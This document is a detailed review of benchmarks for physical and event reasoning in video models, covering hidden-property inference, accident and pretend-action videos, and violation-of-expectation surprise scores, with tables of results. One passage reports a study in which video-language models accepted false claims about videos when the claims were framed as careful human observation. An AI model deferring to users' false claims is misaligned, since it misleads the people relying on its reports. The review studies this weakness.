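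CPL, which Chen and colleagues designed for the task, tracks each object, matches it across videos by its appearance and infers its properties from its path. After they trained it on the correct property labels, it identified mass correctly 90.4% of the time and charge relations 90.8% of the time, whereas a similar network given only the target video scored 59.4% and 70.2%. The reference videos therefore contain the information, and a network can extract it if it is trained on the property labels. Even with the true properties, CPL got about a quarter of the "what would happen if" options wrong, so predicting the consequences was a separate difficulty, as it was for DPI-Net.

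Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Physical Reasoning of Objects and Events from Videos*, later added real videos of objects that differ in mass and magnetism. People correctly judged 95.0% of the options about what happens next. The best model got 64.3%, hardly more than the 61.5% of a model that read only the question. They also tested two general-purpose models, GPT-4V and Gemini, on the simulated sets, and both did poorly. But the researchers gave these models frames from the target video only, so we can't tell from the low scores whether either model could have inferred the properties from the reference videos.

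### Measuring the property directly

A simpler test asks only for the property. Zhan, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Inferring Dynamic Physical Properties from Video Foundation Models*, did this for elasticity, viscosity and friction. Simple measurements reveal all three. The elasticity of a bouncing ball, for example, is

*e* = √(bounce height / drop height),

so a ball that falls from 1 metre and bounces back to 64 centimetres has an elasticity of 0.8. A thick liquid spreads slowly on the ground, and friction determines how quickly a sliding object loses speed.

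The researchers generated 10,000 training videos per property, varying the colours, lighting and camera position independently of the property. They trained a readout on the features of two existing video models, V-JEPA 2 and the video generator DynamiCrafter, to decide which of two videos had the higher value. They put the same question to general-purpose language models that accept video frames. These are the scores on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

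| Model | Elasticity, simulated | Elasticity, real | Viscosity, simulated | Viscosity, real | Friction, simulated | Friction, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| DynamiCrafter | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4o | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.97 |

The two video models' features evidently contain information about all three properties. Kim and colleagues similarly found that V-JEPA's features contain information about the speed of an event. The readouts did not always transfer to real video. V-JEPA 2 fell to chance on real friction videos, and Zhan and colleagues suggest this may be because its readout had relied on the grid lines on the simulated floor. After further training on real videos of other objects and surfaces, V-JEPA 2 reached 0.87.

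The language models showed the opposite pattern. They were close to chance on simulated liquids, but GPT-4o and Gemini were almost perfect on real ones. Zhan and colleagues think the models recognised the type of liquid instead of following its motion. The real liquids ranged from coffee to maple syrup, and anyone who knows what those are can rank them from a photograph. In the simulated videos, colour and lighting carried no such information.

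If that explanation is right, a property such as viscosity is hidden only when the test makers disguise it. Alternatively, the language models may follow motion better in real footage, which is closer to what they trained on. A video of a thick liquid dyed to look like coffee would help decide between these explanations.

### Results from 2026

*PhysMind* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) tested newer models on 384 Physion++ videos of rigid objects, excluding those with dominoes, water or cloth. The paper's own system, also called PhysMind, uses Gemini 3 Flash to direct other programs that rebuild the objects in three dimensions, track them, and find the friction, bounciness and mass ratios that best reproduce the observed motion. The system then continues that motion to predict the outcome.

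Yang and colleagues report accuracy on single videos and on pairs, and the other columns follow from those two:

| System | Accuracy | Both right | Same answer to both | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhysMind | 59.6% | 27.1% | 65.1% | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.1% | 22.4% | 71.4% | 6.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.6% | 14.6% | 74.0% | 11.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 49.0% | 15.1% | 67.7% | 17.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no video | 49.7% | 2.1% | 95.3% | 2.6% |
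| Random answers | 49.0% | 22.9% | 52.1% | 25.0% |

With 384 videos, the threshold for distinguishing a score from chance drops to about 55%, or 57% if each pair counts as a single guess. Only PhysMind and GPT-5.5 exceed it. Both systems usually gave the same answer for both videos in a pair, so their pair accuracies are much lower, and GPT-5.5's is below the 25% expected from guessing.

GPT-5.5 gave different answers for 55 of the 192 pairs and had them the right way round in 43. PhysMind gave different answers for 67 pairs and had them the right way round in 52. A system with no information about the property would get about half of these pairs right, so both models had some information about the property, though only in a minority of pairs.

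That information may not have come from the inference phase, because the objects also move briefly after the prediction phase begins, and this motion may already reflect their friction or mass. Yang and colleagues did not run the version without the revealing motion, which would have shown how much the earlier frames contributed.

PhysMind's lead over GPT-5.5 is six videos, too few to say which is better. GPT-5.5 was also given only 16 frames of each video, which could miss a short bounce. Some failures occurred because models lost track of the objects in question. When Yang and colleagues kept the red and yellow markings on throughout, Gemini 3 Flash solved 13 of the 32 pairs in one friction scenario instead of 4. The same change did not help the other models they retested. OpenAI and Google have since released stronger models.

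GPT-5.5 did far better on CLEVRER, a set of simulated collisions in which the objects' hidden properties do not vary. It correctly judged 90.7% of the options about what happens next. CLEVRER's scenes are also simpler, so hidden properties may not explain the whole difference.

### Outcomes that nothing in the video can settle

Thorpe, Tretiakov and colleagues (2026), in *Physically Viable World Models*, argue that training a model to predict what it will see next cannot guarantee that it learns the physics, because different physical systems can produce the same observations. In one of their simulations, a robot arm pushes a wall with the same movement each time, and the friction of the floor determines whether the wall slides or tips over. They accept that a model might infer the friction from rich enough observations or experiments, but an image of the wall standing still would not be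 enough.

This affects how to interpret Thorpe and colleagues' test of GPT-5.5. They showed it a still image of a ball on a ramp with two walls of jelly in its path. In the simulation, the walls bend and slide but stay upright, because the table has little friction. The most detailed prompt described the ball's material, its release and the collision, but not the table's friction. Some answers predicted sliding and others a collapse, and in related questions the model often listed several possible outcomes. Thorpe and colleagues count this as a failure to predict what happened. But when the image doesn't determine the outcome, leaving it open may be the best available answer.

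An outcome can be unpredictable from appearance alone or from everything in the video. In a standard Physion++ video, appearance is not enough to predict the outcome, but the earlier motion reveals the property it depends on. The result of a fair coin toss is unpredictable from anything in the video if the video stops before the coin lands and does not record the spin precisely enough to calculate the result. To be safe, a researcher could stop the video before the coin leaves the hand.

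The argument about appearance also applies to the coin toss if *a* stands for the entire video. If heads and tails are equally likely given everything the video contains, no model can be expected to score above 50%. A perfect physicist and a random guesser would have the same expected score, so accuracy on such items does not measure understanding.

Such items can still reveal a fault in the data. If a model reliably predicts coin tosses, the answer must have leaked into the test. Perhaps someone cut the clips a few frames later when the coin came up heads, or the model saw the uncut videos in training. Other items made the same way may have the same fault, including those meant to measure understanding. A researcher could mix a few hundred unpredictable items into a test as controls and check that every model scores close to 50% on them.

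The Physion++ videos without the revealing motion come close to this design. On the deformability videos, four of the seven models scored above 57% in that condition, and the highest score was 62.6%. Reporting the score from the best pass through the training data may explain part of this. The brief motion in the prediction phase could explain more, since the two videos in a pair are only certain to match in the first frame of that phase. That motion would be evidence about the property, which this version is not supposed to contain. Testing models on that first frame alone would remove this evidence, and a score reliably above 50% would then point to a fault in the files or the procedure.

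A test needs many items to detect a small leak. If a leak lets a model predict 55% of coin tosses correctly, the test needs about 780 tosses to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A score of 50% doesn't rule out a leak, because a different model might be able to exploit one that this model missed.

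## Surprising events, failed actions and pretended actions

Many everyday scenes have a predictable outcome. For example, someone holding a kettle over a cup usually fills the cup. To test whether a model relies on the usual outcome rather than on what the video shows, researchers find or stage real videos in which something else happens. A model that assumes the usual outcome then gives the wrong answer. The events in these videos are all physically possible, unlike those in some other tests.

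Expecting what usually happens is a fault only if the video can no longer change the model's answer. Shin and colleagues make a similar argument about cues in text.

### Accidents in three parts

*Black Swan* (2024) introduced BlackSwanSuite, a benchmark with 15,469 questions about 1,655 short videos of accidents, pranks and other mishaps. The videos come from Oops!, a collection of YouTube "fail" clips in which annotators have marked the moment when things go wrong. Software cut each video into a setup, a surprise and an aftermath. In a ten-second clip with an accident at five seconds, the setup would be the first four seconds and the aftermath the last two.

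One annotator per video watched the parts in stages. After watching the setup, the annotator wrote three guesses about what would happen next. After the aftermath, they marked which guesses were still possible and replaced the others. Finally, they watched the middle, judged their guesses again and described what had happened.

Models get three tasks. In Forecaster, they see only the setup and predict what comes next. In Detective, they see the setup and the aftermath and explain what happened in between. In Reporter, they see the whole video. Detective and Reporter also include multiple-choice questions with three options, and yes-or-no questions about whether one of the annotator's guesses fits. Most of the wrong options are guesses that the annotator made about the same scene and later rejected, so they are plausible.

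These are some of the scores, in per cent:

| | Detective, multiple choice | Detective, yes or no | Reporter, multiple choice | Reporter, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65.1 | 62.4 | 79.3 | 60.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58.7 | 63.2 | 71.0 | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-Video | 55.9 | 59.3 | 69.6 | 55.1 |
| VideoChat2 | 29.9 | 63.0 | 51.6 | 44.3 |
| People | 90.0 | 85.3 | 95.3 | 92.0 |
| Guessing | 33.3 | 50.0 | 33.3 | 50.0 |

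The human scores come from small samples of questions, and each is the better of two students' results. On the yes-or-no questions, a model can beat 50% by always saying no if most of the guesses are false. VideoChat2 had the lowest multiple-choice scores but almost matched the best model on Detective's yes-or-no questions, which suggests that a model can score in the low sixties there without much understanding.

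### Failing to predict and failing to revise

A model that fails to predict the accident from the setup has not necessarily made a mistake. The setup leaves several outcomes open, and the usual one is often the most likely, but these videos are in the benchmark because something unusual followed. For Forecaster, the researchers therefore compared predictions with the annotators' guesses rather than the real outcome, and had people rate how well the predictions fitted the setup. On a five-point scale for correctness, the raters gave GPT-4o's predictions 3.72 and people's predictions 3.38, perhaps partly because GPT-4o wrote more polished sentences.

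The whole video shows the outcome, so a model that still accepts the usual story after seeing it has either missed what happened or let its expectation outweigh it. This error is therefore much better evidence of a shortcut than failing to predict the surprise. People did better on the yes-or-no questions when they could see the surprise (92.0%, up from 85.3%), but GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse. The two tasks use different guesses, so the models' scores could have dropped because the guesses in the Reporter task, which shows the whole video, are harder to judge, though people evidently didn't find them harder.

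In one clip, a man swings a pillow at a Christmas tree, and ornaments fly off towards a woman. After seeing the whole video, models failed to reject a false hypothesis containing the words "hits the other person". Yet all of them chose correctly when given three descriptions of the same video to pick from.

The contrast makes the example harder to interpret. The models may have detected what the pillow hit and still accepted a hypothesis that was mostly right. Or they may have failed to detect it and chosen the correct description by its wording, which could differ because its writer had seen more of the video than the writers of some other options.

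Models may also just tend to agree with what they are told. Sethuraman, Khosla and colleagues (2026), in *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models*, tested this with false claims about videos, such as that someone poured milk out of a bowl when they had poured it in. The prompt presented each claim as the observation of someone who had studied the video carefully. People rejected 89.6% of the claims, Gemini 2.5 Pro 78.9%, GPT-5-nano 48.1%, and the other nine models between 25.5% and 41.0%. Sethuraman and colleagues acknowledge that, without true claims for comparison, they can't distinguish deference to the user from a general habit of saying yes. Either would lower a model's score on the false hypotheses in BlackSwanSuite, even if the model had seen the event correctly. Separate scores for true and false hypotheses would help to show how much this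 tendency affects the results.

The benchmark results show that models often fail to reject annotators' plausible hypotheses when the video contradicts them. The Decoder's news report, *Researchers used 1,600 YouTube fail videos to show AI models struggle with surprises*, describes the models as sticking to their own first guesses, but the benchmark didn't test this because the hypotheses came from the annotators.

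GPT-4o's written reasoning about another clip is more direct evidence of an expectation. In the clip, a garbage truck lifts a tree, malfunctions and drops it. GPT-4o was shown only the setup and aftermath. In its reasoning, it identified the tree held by the truck, then treated some green bins as a sign of routine collection. It answered that the truck would park and collect the trash. This reasoning follows the usual course of garbage collection, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its score on 150 Detective questions from 71.8% to 77.1% and lowered it on 150 Reporter questions from 75.4% to 71.8%, a change of fewer than ten questions in each case.

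Some failures come from poor perception. When the researchers gave LLaVA-Video human descriptions of the setup and aftermath, its score on 150 Detective questions rose from 58.6% to 65.0%. Adding a human comparison of the two parts raised it to 68.6%, still far below the human score.

*Black Swan* also reports lower scores on a hard subset of Detective questions, for which the annotator's explanations all proved wrong once the middle of the video was visible. GPT-4o scored 57.0% on these and 67.1% on the rest. The researchers suggest that models struggle with highly unpredictable events. However, Detective counts an answer as right if it fits the setup and the aftermath, so the "right" answers in the hard subset are explanations that turned out to be false. A lower score there means that the model agreed less often with the annotator's reasonable but mistaken explanations.

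### Noticing that an expectation has failed

Ravi, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *SPIKE-RL*, tested whether a model's own probabilities register the surprise. Their method, SPIKE, has a model write several guesses about what will happen next. It calculates how probable the model finds each guess before and after seeing the next frame, then measures the shift as

Σ *P*(after) × ln(*P*(after) / *P*(before)),

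summed over the guesses. If two guesses go from 90% and 10% to 20% and 80%, the shift is about 1.36. If nothing changes, it is zero.

On Oops! videos, the largest shift in Qwen2.5-VL-7B's probabilities fell within a quarter of a second of the marked accident 60.0% of the time. When Ravi and colleagues asked the same model to rate frames for surprise, its ratings met the same standard 6.6% of the time. Abrupt movement could explain part of the success, but a method that used only the amount of motion reached 23.1%. The model's probabilities thus contained information about the surprise that was missing from its direct answers.

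Using this information to choose which frames the model sees helped only a little. The model scored 67.2% on BlackSwanSuite, apparently in the Reporter multiple-choice version, with evenly spaced frames and 68.8% with frames chosen by SPIKE. A version with further training reached 69.5%. Missing the crucial frames therefore seems to explain few of this model's errors, at least on multiple-choice questions.

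### Pouring from an empty kettle

Accident videos are unposed, so a surprising clip usually has no matching clip of the ordinary event. Staging the action gives the test maker more control. The people who filmed Something-Something v2 followed short instructions, some of which told them to pretend to perform an action. For example, a person might go through the motions of opening a lid but leave it closed. The objects and most of the movement match the real action, so a model has to detect whether the action had its usual result.

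In *Perception Test*, Pătrăucean, Smaira and colleagues (2023) extended this idea to longer activities. They wrote 37 scripts, each with two to five variations, and about 100 participants filmed them at home with everyday objects. In some variations, a person makes tea normally except for one step, such as pouring from an empty kettle. In others, someone only pretends to tie their shoelaces, or ties the laces of the two shoes together. Participants also put objects in odd places, such as a shoe on the table, and added irrelevant actions like clapping or hitting the kettle with a spoon.

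The variations of a script share the same questions and options, but the right answer depends on what the person did. The benchmark has 38,060 multiple-choice items and only 132 different questions, so each question goes with an average of 288 videos. The design resembles matched pairs, except that different people film the variations in different rooms, so the videos also differ in other, largely random ways.

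Using the same question for several videos removes the text cue only if each answer is right equally often. Pătrăucean and colleagues compared models with a simple rule that picks whichever option was most often right for that question in the training videos. SeViLA, the best model not trained on the benchmark, failed to beat a version of the rule that used only eight examples. After training on the benchmark, SeViLA beat the full rule, but mainly on questions about the meaning of actions and objects. In the other areas, it may have learned little more than the usual answers. Shin and colleagues later found that fine-tuning on other videos raised text-only scores, which shows that models can still find cues in the wording.

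In 2023, people answered 91.4% of the questions correctly, while SeViLA scored 46.2% without training on the benchmark and 62.0% after training on it. Most of that gap has since closed, with Gemini 3.6 Flash scoring 82.6% in Piercy and colleagues' 2026 tests. The human score came from 30 participants and 126 questions, so the remaining nine-point gap is approximate.

Most questions concern other things, such as counting or remembering objects, so the overall score doesn't measure how well a model recognises failed or pretended actions. In 2023, Pătrăucean and colleagues trained a model called ActionFormer to label the actions in each video, and found that it confused some real and pretended actions, such as ironing and pretending to iron. It also tended to mistake rare actions for common ones, so a lack of examples may explain some of these errors.

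If people exaggerate their movements when they pretend, a model could learn a new shortcut: recognising the acting without checking whether the action succeeded. Filming people who sincerely try and fail would help rule this out.

### Describing what should have happened

Researchers can also edit an ordinary video so that it departs from the usual course of events. Sethuraman and colleagues did this in several ways for REVEAL, a set of tests they ran on up to 12 models.

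One test uses cooking videos edited to change the usual order of the steps. If the video shows someone serving the food before cutting the vegetables, a question might ask which action comes last. One of the four options is right for the edited video, another is what would normally come last, and the other two are wrong either way. People answered 94.9% of these questions correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 69.1% correctly. GPT-5-nano scored 24.5%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 16.0%, far enough below 25% to suggest that it was following the usual order.

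Sethuraman and colleagues asked similar questions about blank and unrelated videos, with an option for saying that the video doesn't provide the answer. Across all three conditions, between 56% and 70% of each model's errors were the answer that the usual recipe would suggest, compared with about a third if the errors were random. On ten-second blank videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro got 9.3% right, and 70.9% of its errors followed the recipe. About 64% of all its answers therefore described what should have happened, although the screen was black. The blank videos show that models guess from the text when they have no evidence, but only the reordered videos test whether they do so when the evidence contradicts the guess.

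For another test, the researchers cut an important action out of 100 first-person videos. Models either chose the sequence of actions from four options or summarised in one sentence only what was visible. A third test used home videos with two kinds of anomaly. Some were visible in single frames, such as a colour tint, visual noise or a superimposed bus. Others disrupted time, for example by shuffling five seconds of frames, removing eight to ten seconds or mixing in scenes from another video. These are the shares of correct answers, in per cent:

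| | Missing action, four options | Missing action, summary | Visual anomalies | Time anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 82.0 | 78.0 | 93.0 | 97.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.0 | 38.0 | 91.3 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 64.0 | 32.0 | 78.8 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 40.0 | 25.0 | 56.2 | 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.0 | 18.0 | 19.3 | 2.9 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 62% of the summaries. Another language model marked the summaries and rejected any that contained a detail absent from a reference description, including an inferred cause or intention, so 62% is an upper limit on how often Gemini described the missing action. People failed on 22% of their summaries, and some people described actions they had expected but not seen.

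The time anomalies measure expectation even less directly, because a model fails if it doesn't report the problem, whether or not it describes a normal sequence instead. Sampling may also hide some of the evidence, since the open models received 64 frames, or about two per second for a half-minute video, and a cut appears as a single jump between frames. Still, shuffling five seconds would put about ten of those frames in the wrong order. The larger Qwen model was much better than the smaller one at finding visual anomalies but no better at finding disruptions in time.

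Sethuraman and colleagues also played videos backwards. In a reversed video of a burning candle, the candle grows back, but a model described it as melting. To find out whether models detect the direction of time and then lose it, or never detect it, the researchers trained simple classifiers on the internal features of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to distinguish 1,300 clips from their reversals. The classifiers were right 73.1% of the time with features from the part of the model that processes images, 66% to 68% of the time with features from the early layers of the language model, and close to chance with features from the two later layers tested.

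The researchers conclude that learned expectations override the visual input. The direction does become harder to extract, but the language model could also cause this by compressing the video or storing the direction in a form that a simple classifier can't read. The result also comes from a single small model from 2025. The commercial models that Liu and colleagues tested in 2026 could usually distinguish a video from its reversal when given answer options.

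### Examples that correct an expectation

A few examples in the prompt might be enough to change a model's answer if the model can see the evidence but follows its expectation. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with still images in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors*. A model shown a peacock with three legs may say that the peacock has two. The researchers first showed the model other animals, some with unusual numbers of legs, along with the correct counts. If the model then counts the peacock's legs correctly, it must already have been able to count them, because the examples didn't change its parameters.

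They used five tasks: counting legs, naming an animal's colour, naming the shape of a traffic sign, and judging which way an object faces or where it is relative to another. Some images match the usual expectation and others contradict it. The examples included each possible answer equally often where possible, so that a model could not gain by copying the most common one. These are the changes in accuracy for Qwen3-VL after 16 examples, in percentage points:

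| Model size | Images that contradict the expectation | Images that match it |
|---|---|---|
| 235 billion parameters | +27.2 | +2.9 |
| 32 billion parameters | +15.1 | −1.6 |

Wang and colleagues argue that if the examples had only taught the answer format, accuracy would have risen about equally on normal and altered images. But accuracy on normal images was already near its maximum, which weakens this argument. The examples also mixed normal and altered images, which may have taught the models to expect something unusual. The leg-counting results fit this explanation, since the 32-billion-parameter model gained 32.6 points on unusual animals but lost 7.0 on normal ones. In the other four tasks, its accuracy on normal images fell by less than four points, so a general preference for unusual answers probably explains only a small part of the gain.

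Four other families of models with about 30 billion parameters also improved, by 11.5 to 30.3 points across both kinds of image. Qwen3-VL models with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved less, and their gains were less specific to the unusual images. Wang and colleagues report that examples help little when a model lacks the underlying visual skill.

The equivalent for video would be to show a model a few completed and pretended actions before asking about a new one. Success would suggest that the model could already distinguish them, but failure could mean either that it can't follow the movement or that it didn't learn from the example clips.

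## Impossible events and the measurement of surprise

Accidents and pretended actions are unusual but possible. Other test videos show events that break the laws of physics, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out. If a model has learned how objects behave, its predictions should be further off when the ball fails to appear than when it reappears. Researchers can measure this without asking the model questions, so the test also works for models that can't answer them.

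The method comes from developmental psychology, where it is called violation of expectation. Psychologists show infants two similar scenes, one of them impossible, and measure how long the infants look at each. If an infant looks longer at the impossible scene, this suggests that the infant expected something else, but the scene could also have been more interesting. As Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) note in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, psychologists try to limit this problem by first familiarizing the infants with the display. The same problem arises with video models, whose predictions can fail for reasons other than physics.

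### Computing a surprise score

A model's surprise score is its prediction error on a video. Garrido and colleagues computed it for V-JEPA, which predicts features instead of pixels. The model takes a few frames and predicts the features of the frames that come next, and the researchers compare these with the features that the model computes from the real frames. The surprise at time *t* is

*S*(*t*) = Σ |predicted feature − actual feature|,

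summed over the features. They repeat this from every second frame and average the results over the video. A pair counts as correct if

average surprise (impossible) − average surprise (possible) > 0.

Guessing gets 50% of these pairs right, compared with 25% under the pair accuracy described earlier, because one comparison settles both videos.

Here is an invented example with four measurements per video:

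| | Ball approaches the screen | Ball is behind it | Ball should come out | Afterwards | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Impossible | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The impossible version scores 0.02 higher, so the pair is correct.

Real differences can be even smaller. In 60 pairs of videos where the impossible version showed an object vanishing or appearing from nowhere, V-JEPA's average surprise was about 0.56, and the impossible version scored only 0.008 higher on average. Scores varied more than that between scenes, with a standard deviation of 0.012 to 0.016. Comparing two versions of the same scene removes most of this variation.

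Judging a video without its partner is much harder. On a larger set of test videos, V-JEPA chose wrongly in at most 0.3% of pairs. When the researchers compared possible and impossible videos from different scenes, the possible one had the higher average surprise 37% to 39% of the time. Using each video's highest surprise instead reduced this to between 19% and 30%, because a single peak depends less on how hard the rest of the scene is to predict.

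### What V-JEPA detected

Garrido and colleagues trained V-JEPA on about two million ordinary videos, with no examples from the tests, and then tested it on three sets of paired videos.

| Test set | Videos | Properties tested | V-JEPA's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntPhys | About 360, simulated | 3 | 98% |
| GRASP | About 4,000, simulated | 10 | 66% |
| InfLevel-lab | About 4,000, filmed | 3 | 62% |

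They computed surprise the same way for VideoMAEv2, a model that predicts pixels. They also showed pairs of videos to two language models that accept video, Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and asked which one was impossible. All three models did only slightly better than untrained versions of V-JEPA.

V-JEPA has no built-in notion of an object, and nobody labelled its training videos as possible or impossible. The researchers conclude that an understanding of intuitive physics emerges when a model learns its own features and uses them to make predictions. They argue that a network doesn't need the innate "core knowledge" that some psychologists attribute to infants. A version trained on only 128 hours of unique video still got over 70% of the pairs right for each property in IntPhys.

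The evidence is strongest for IntPhys, in which objects vanish, change shape or jump from place to place. On GRASP, a smaller V-JEPA detected 98.1% of violations in which an object lacked support, compared with 58.4% for untrained networks. It did not significantly outperform them on collisions, solid objects passing through each other or sudden changes of colour. The researchers found that untrained networks could exploit accidental differences between the videos, so accuracy above 50% on GRASP is not enough to show knowledge of physics.

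The low average on InfLevel-lab has a different explanation. Two of its three properties depend on an earlier clip that shows, for example, whether a cup has a bottom. V-JEPA processes only three or four seconds at a time, so it no longer has that information when an object drops. On the third property, whether objects continue to exist when out of sight, the smaller V-JEPA scored 72.1%.

The comparison with language models is less informative because those models had to give their judgement in words. Gemini did not choose between the two videos in 10% to 15% of cases, for instance when it answered that both were plausible, and the researchers counted these cases as errors.

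### IntPhys 2

Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) released *IntPhys 2* in June 2025, partly because V-JEPA had almost reached the maximum score on the original set. It has 1,416 simulated videos and tests four principles:

- **Permanence:** objects don't appear or vanish.
- **Immutability:** they keep their shape and structure.
- **Spatio-temporal continuity:** they move along continuous paths.
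- **Solidity:** they don't pass through each other.

Each scene has four versions. In one scene, a ball rolls down a path that may have a brick in it:

| | Ball changes direction | Ball goes straight on |
|---|---|---|
| Brick in the path | Possible | Impossible |
| No brick | Impossible | Possible |

To identify the impossible videos, a model has to relate the brick to the ball's path, because each appears once in a possible video and once in an impossible one. *IntPhys* (2018) used the same design, but in simple scenes with a fixed camera. *IntPhys 2* applies it to varied, realistic settings, where objects also go out of sight in more natural ways, such as when the camera turns away and comes back. GRASP's designers intended its videos to be judged one at a time, which may be why differences unrelated to physics remained between the paired versions.

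These are the scores, in per cent:

| | Original IntPhys | IntPhys 2, main set | IntPhys 2, held-out set |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3 | 53.8 | 54.7 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2 | 57.5 | 56.4 |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4 | 49.4 | 48.8 |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 56.4 | 55.6 | 56.1 |
| People | | 96.4 | 92.4 |

V-JEPA lost more than 44 points, and the best model in the main set scored about 39 points below people, even though people had the harder task. People judged each video separately, with each result decided by a majority of three, while the predictive models only had to assign the higher error to the impossible video in each pair.

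Even the models' small advantage over guessing is uncertain. For most models, Bordes and colleagues tried about a dozen settings and reported the best result on the main set, which favours settings that did well by chance. They tested the models on the held-out set only once, using those best settings. V-JEPA 2's score there corresponds to 97 correct answers on 172 pairs, and random guessing would do at least that well about 5% of the time.

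The drop doesn't prove that V-JEPA used a shortcut on the original set. Objects stay hidden longer in IntPhys 2, and a model that no longer has the frames showing an object can't detect that the object has changed. Camera movement seems a less likely explanation, because V-JEPA and V-JEPA 2 did no better when the camera was fixed.

### Small differences and noise

Su, LeGris and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model would learn more from the kind of video a child sees. In *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data*, they trained V-JEPA on 472 hours of video from head-mounted cameras worn by three young children. It scored 50% on IntPhys 2. Three other models, trained on different videos or with different methods, scored between 52% and 54%.

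Su and colleagues then plotted surprise frame by frame for two pairs of videos, one that all the V-JEPA models classified correctly and one that they all got wrong. In both pairs, the curves for the possible and impossible videos were nearly the same. They conclude that accuracy based on average surprise is very sensitive to noise, since a tiny shift in either curve can change which average is higher.

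Two pairs are weak evidence about a whole benchmark, and a small difference is not necessarily noise. On the original IntPhys, the differences were also tiny, but almost all of them pointed the right way. What matters is how large the effect of the violation is compared with the random variation. Suppose the violation adds *d* to the difference between the two averages, and random variation follows a bell curve with standard deviation *σ*. The share of correct pairs is then

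Φ(*d*/*σ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable is below *x*. If *σ* is half of *d*, 98% of the pairs come out right. If *σ* is five times *d*, the figure is 58%. A score in the fifties could therefore come from a weak response to every violation or a clear response to a few of them. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these cases.

IntPhys 2 includes a small set of videos that could help measure this noise. Bordes and colleagues recorded the same scenes three times, with barely visible differences such as the movement of clouds. If the surprise score varies as much between recordings of one possible event as between the possible and impossible versions, the result for that pair isn't reliable.

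### Where in the picture the error occurs

An average over the whole picture also includes error unrelated to the violation. In *Probing Where Surprise Happens*, Xu and Cai (2026) marked the region of each frame where the object differs between the two versions, starting when the versions diverge. They then compared the usual score, which they call global, with a local score that counts only the error in that region.

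The two scores often disagreed. Xu and Cai trained a small V-JEPA on head-camera video from young children and tested an early version of it on 150 simulated pairs from a dataset called Physical Concepts:

| | Local score right | Local score wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Global score right** | 47 | 19 |
| **Global score wrong** | 24 | 60 |

In one of the 24 pairs that only the local score got right, the impossible video had the higher error where the violation happened, but error in the rest of the picture reversed the global result. In one of the 19 pairs that only the global score got right, the possible video had the higher error at the location of the violation, and unrelated error elsewhere made the impossible video's average higher by 0.0007.

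These counts come from a model that hardly detected violations. The global score was right for 44% of the pairs and the local score for 47%, both slightly below chance, so much of the disagreement may be random. The model was also at an unusual stage of training. The two scores agreed on about 89% of pairs before training and again at the end, but on only about 59% at one point shortly after the version in the table.

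The result for the version of V-JEPA that Su and colleagues trained is more worrying. The model got about 80% of the continuity pairs in Physical Concepts right by the global score, but only 54% by the local score. Most of its advantage over guessing came from error outside the marked region, so a researcher with only the global score might conclude too readily that the model had learned that objects move along continuous paths. That error could still be a response to the violation, because V-JEPA's features for one part of the picture also depend on the other parts. For the larger original V-JEPA, local scoring raised accuracy on the same property from about 68% to 73%.

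### Motion as a cue

In one IntPhys pair, three of the four models that Xu and Cai compared had more error for the possible video than for the impossible one in the region where the violation occurred. They suggest this could be because an object was moving there only in the possible video, but add that the idea needs testing.

The invented example above shows how this could happen. In the possible video, the ball comes out from behind the screen, so the model has to predict its movement and the error stays at 0.54. In the impossible video, the ball has vanished, so the model only has to predict an empty floor and the error drops to 0.50. If both videos continue like this for three more measurements, the average error becomes 0.534 for the possible video and 0.529 for the impossible one. The pair now counts as wrong, although the model's error rose sharply at the moment of the violation.

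Motion would then be a non-causal cue. It raises the surprise score because moving things are harder to predict, but it isn't what makes an event impossible. Adding a second rolling ball to the possible video would leave the event possible. The decision rule here comes partly from the researchers, since V-JEPA only makes predictions and they treat the video with the higher error as impossible.

The same cue can also produce right answers. Garrido and colleagues relabelled the InfLevel-lab videos as if every cup had a bottom, so models no longer needed the earlier clip. In the possible version, an object drops into the cup and nothing more happens. In the impossible one, it falls through and bounces on the table. V-JEPA's accuracy rose, but so did the accuracy of untrained networks. The researchers warn that the bouncing makes the impossible video harder to predict in any case.

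The four-version design prevents motion from raising a score in this way, but motion can still lower it. In the brick scene, suppose that a violation adds *v* to the average error and that going straight on adds *m* compared with changing direction. The differences between the impossible and possible versions are then

*v* + *m* with the brick, and *v* − *m* without it.

If *v* is zero, the model gets exactly one pair right and scores 50%. But it also scores 50% if *v* is above zero and smaller than the size of *m*, so a model could respond to every violation and still appear to be guessing. Averaging the two differences cancels *m* and leaves *v*, so a score for the whole scene would be more informative. This assumes that the two effects add up, which may not be true of a real network.

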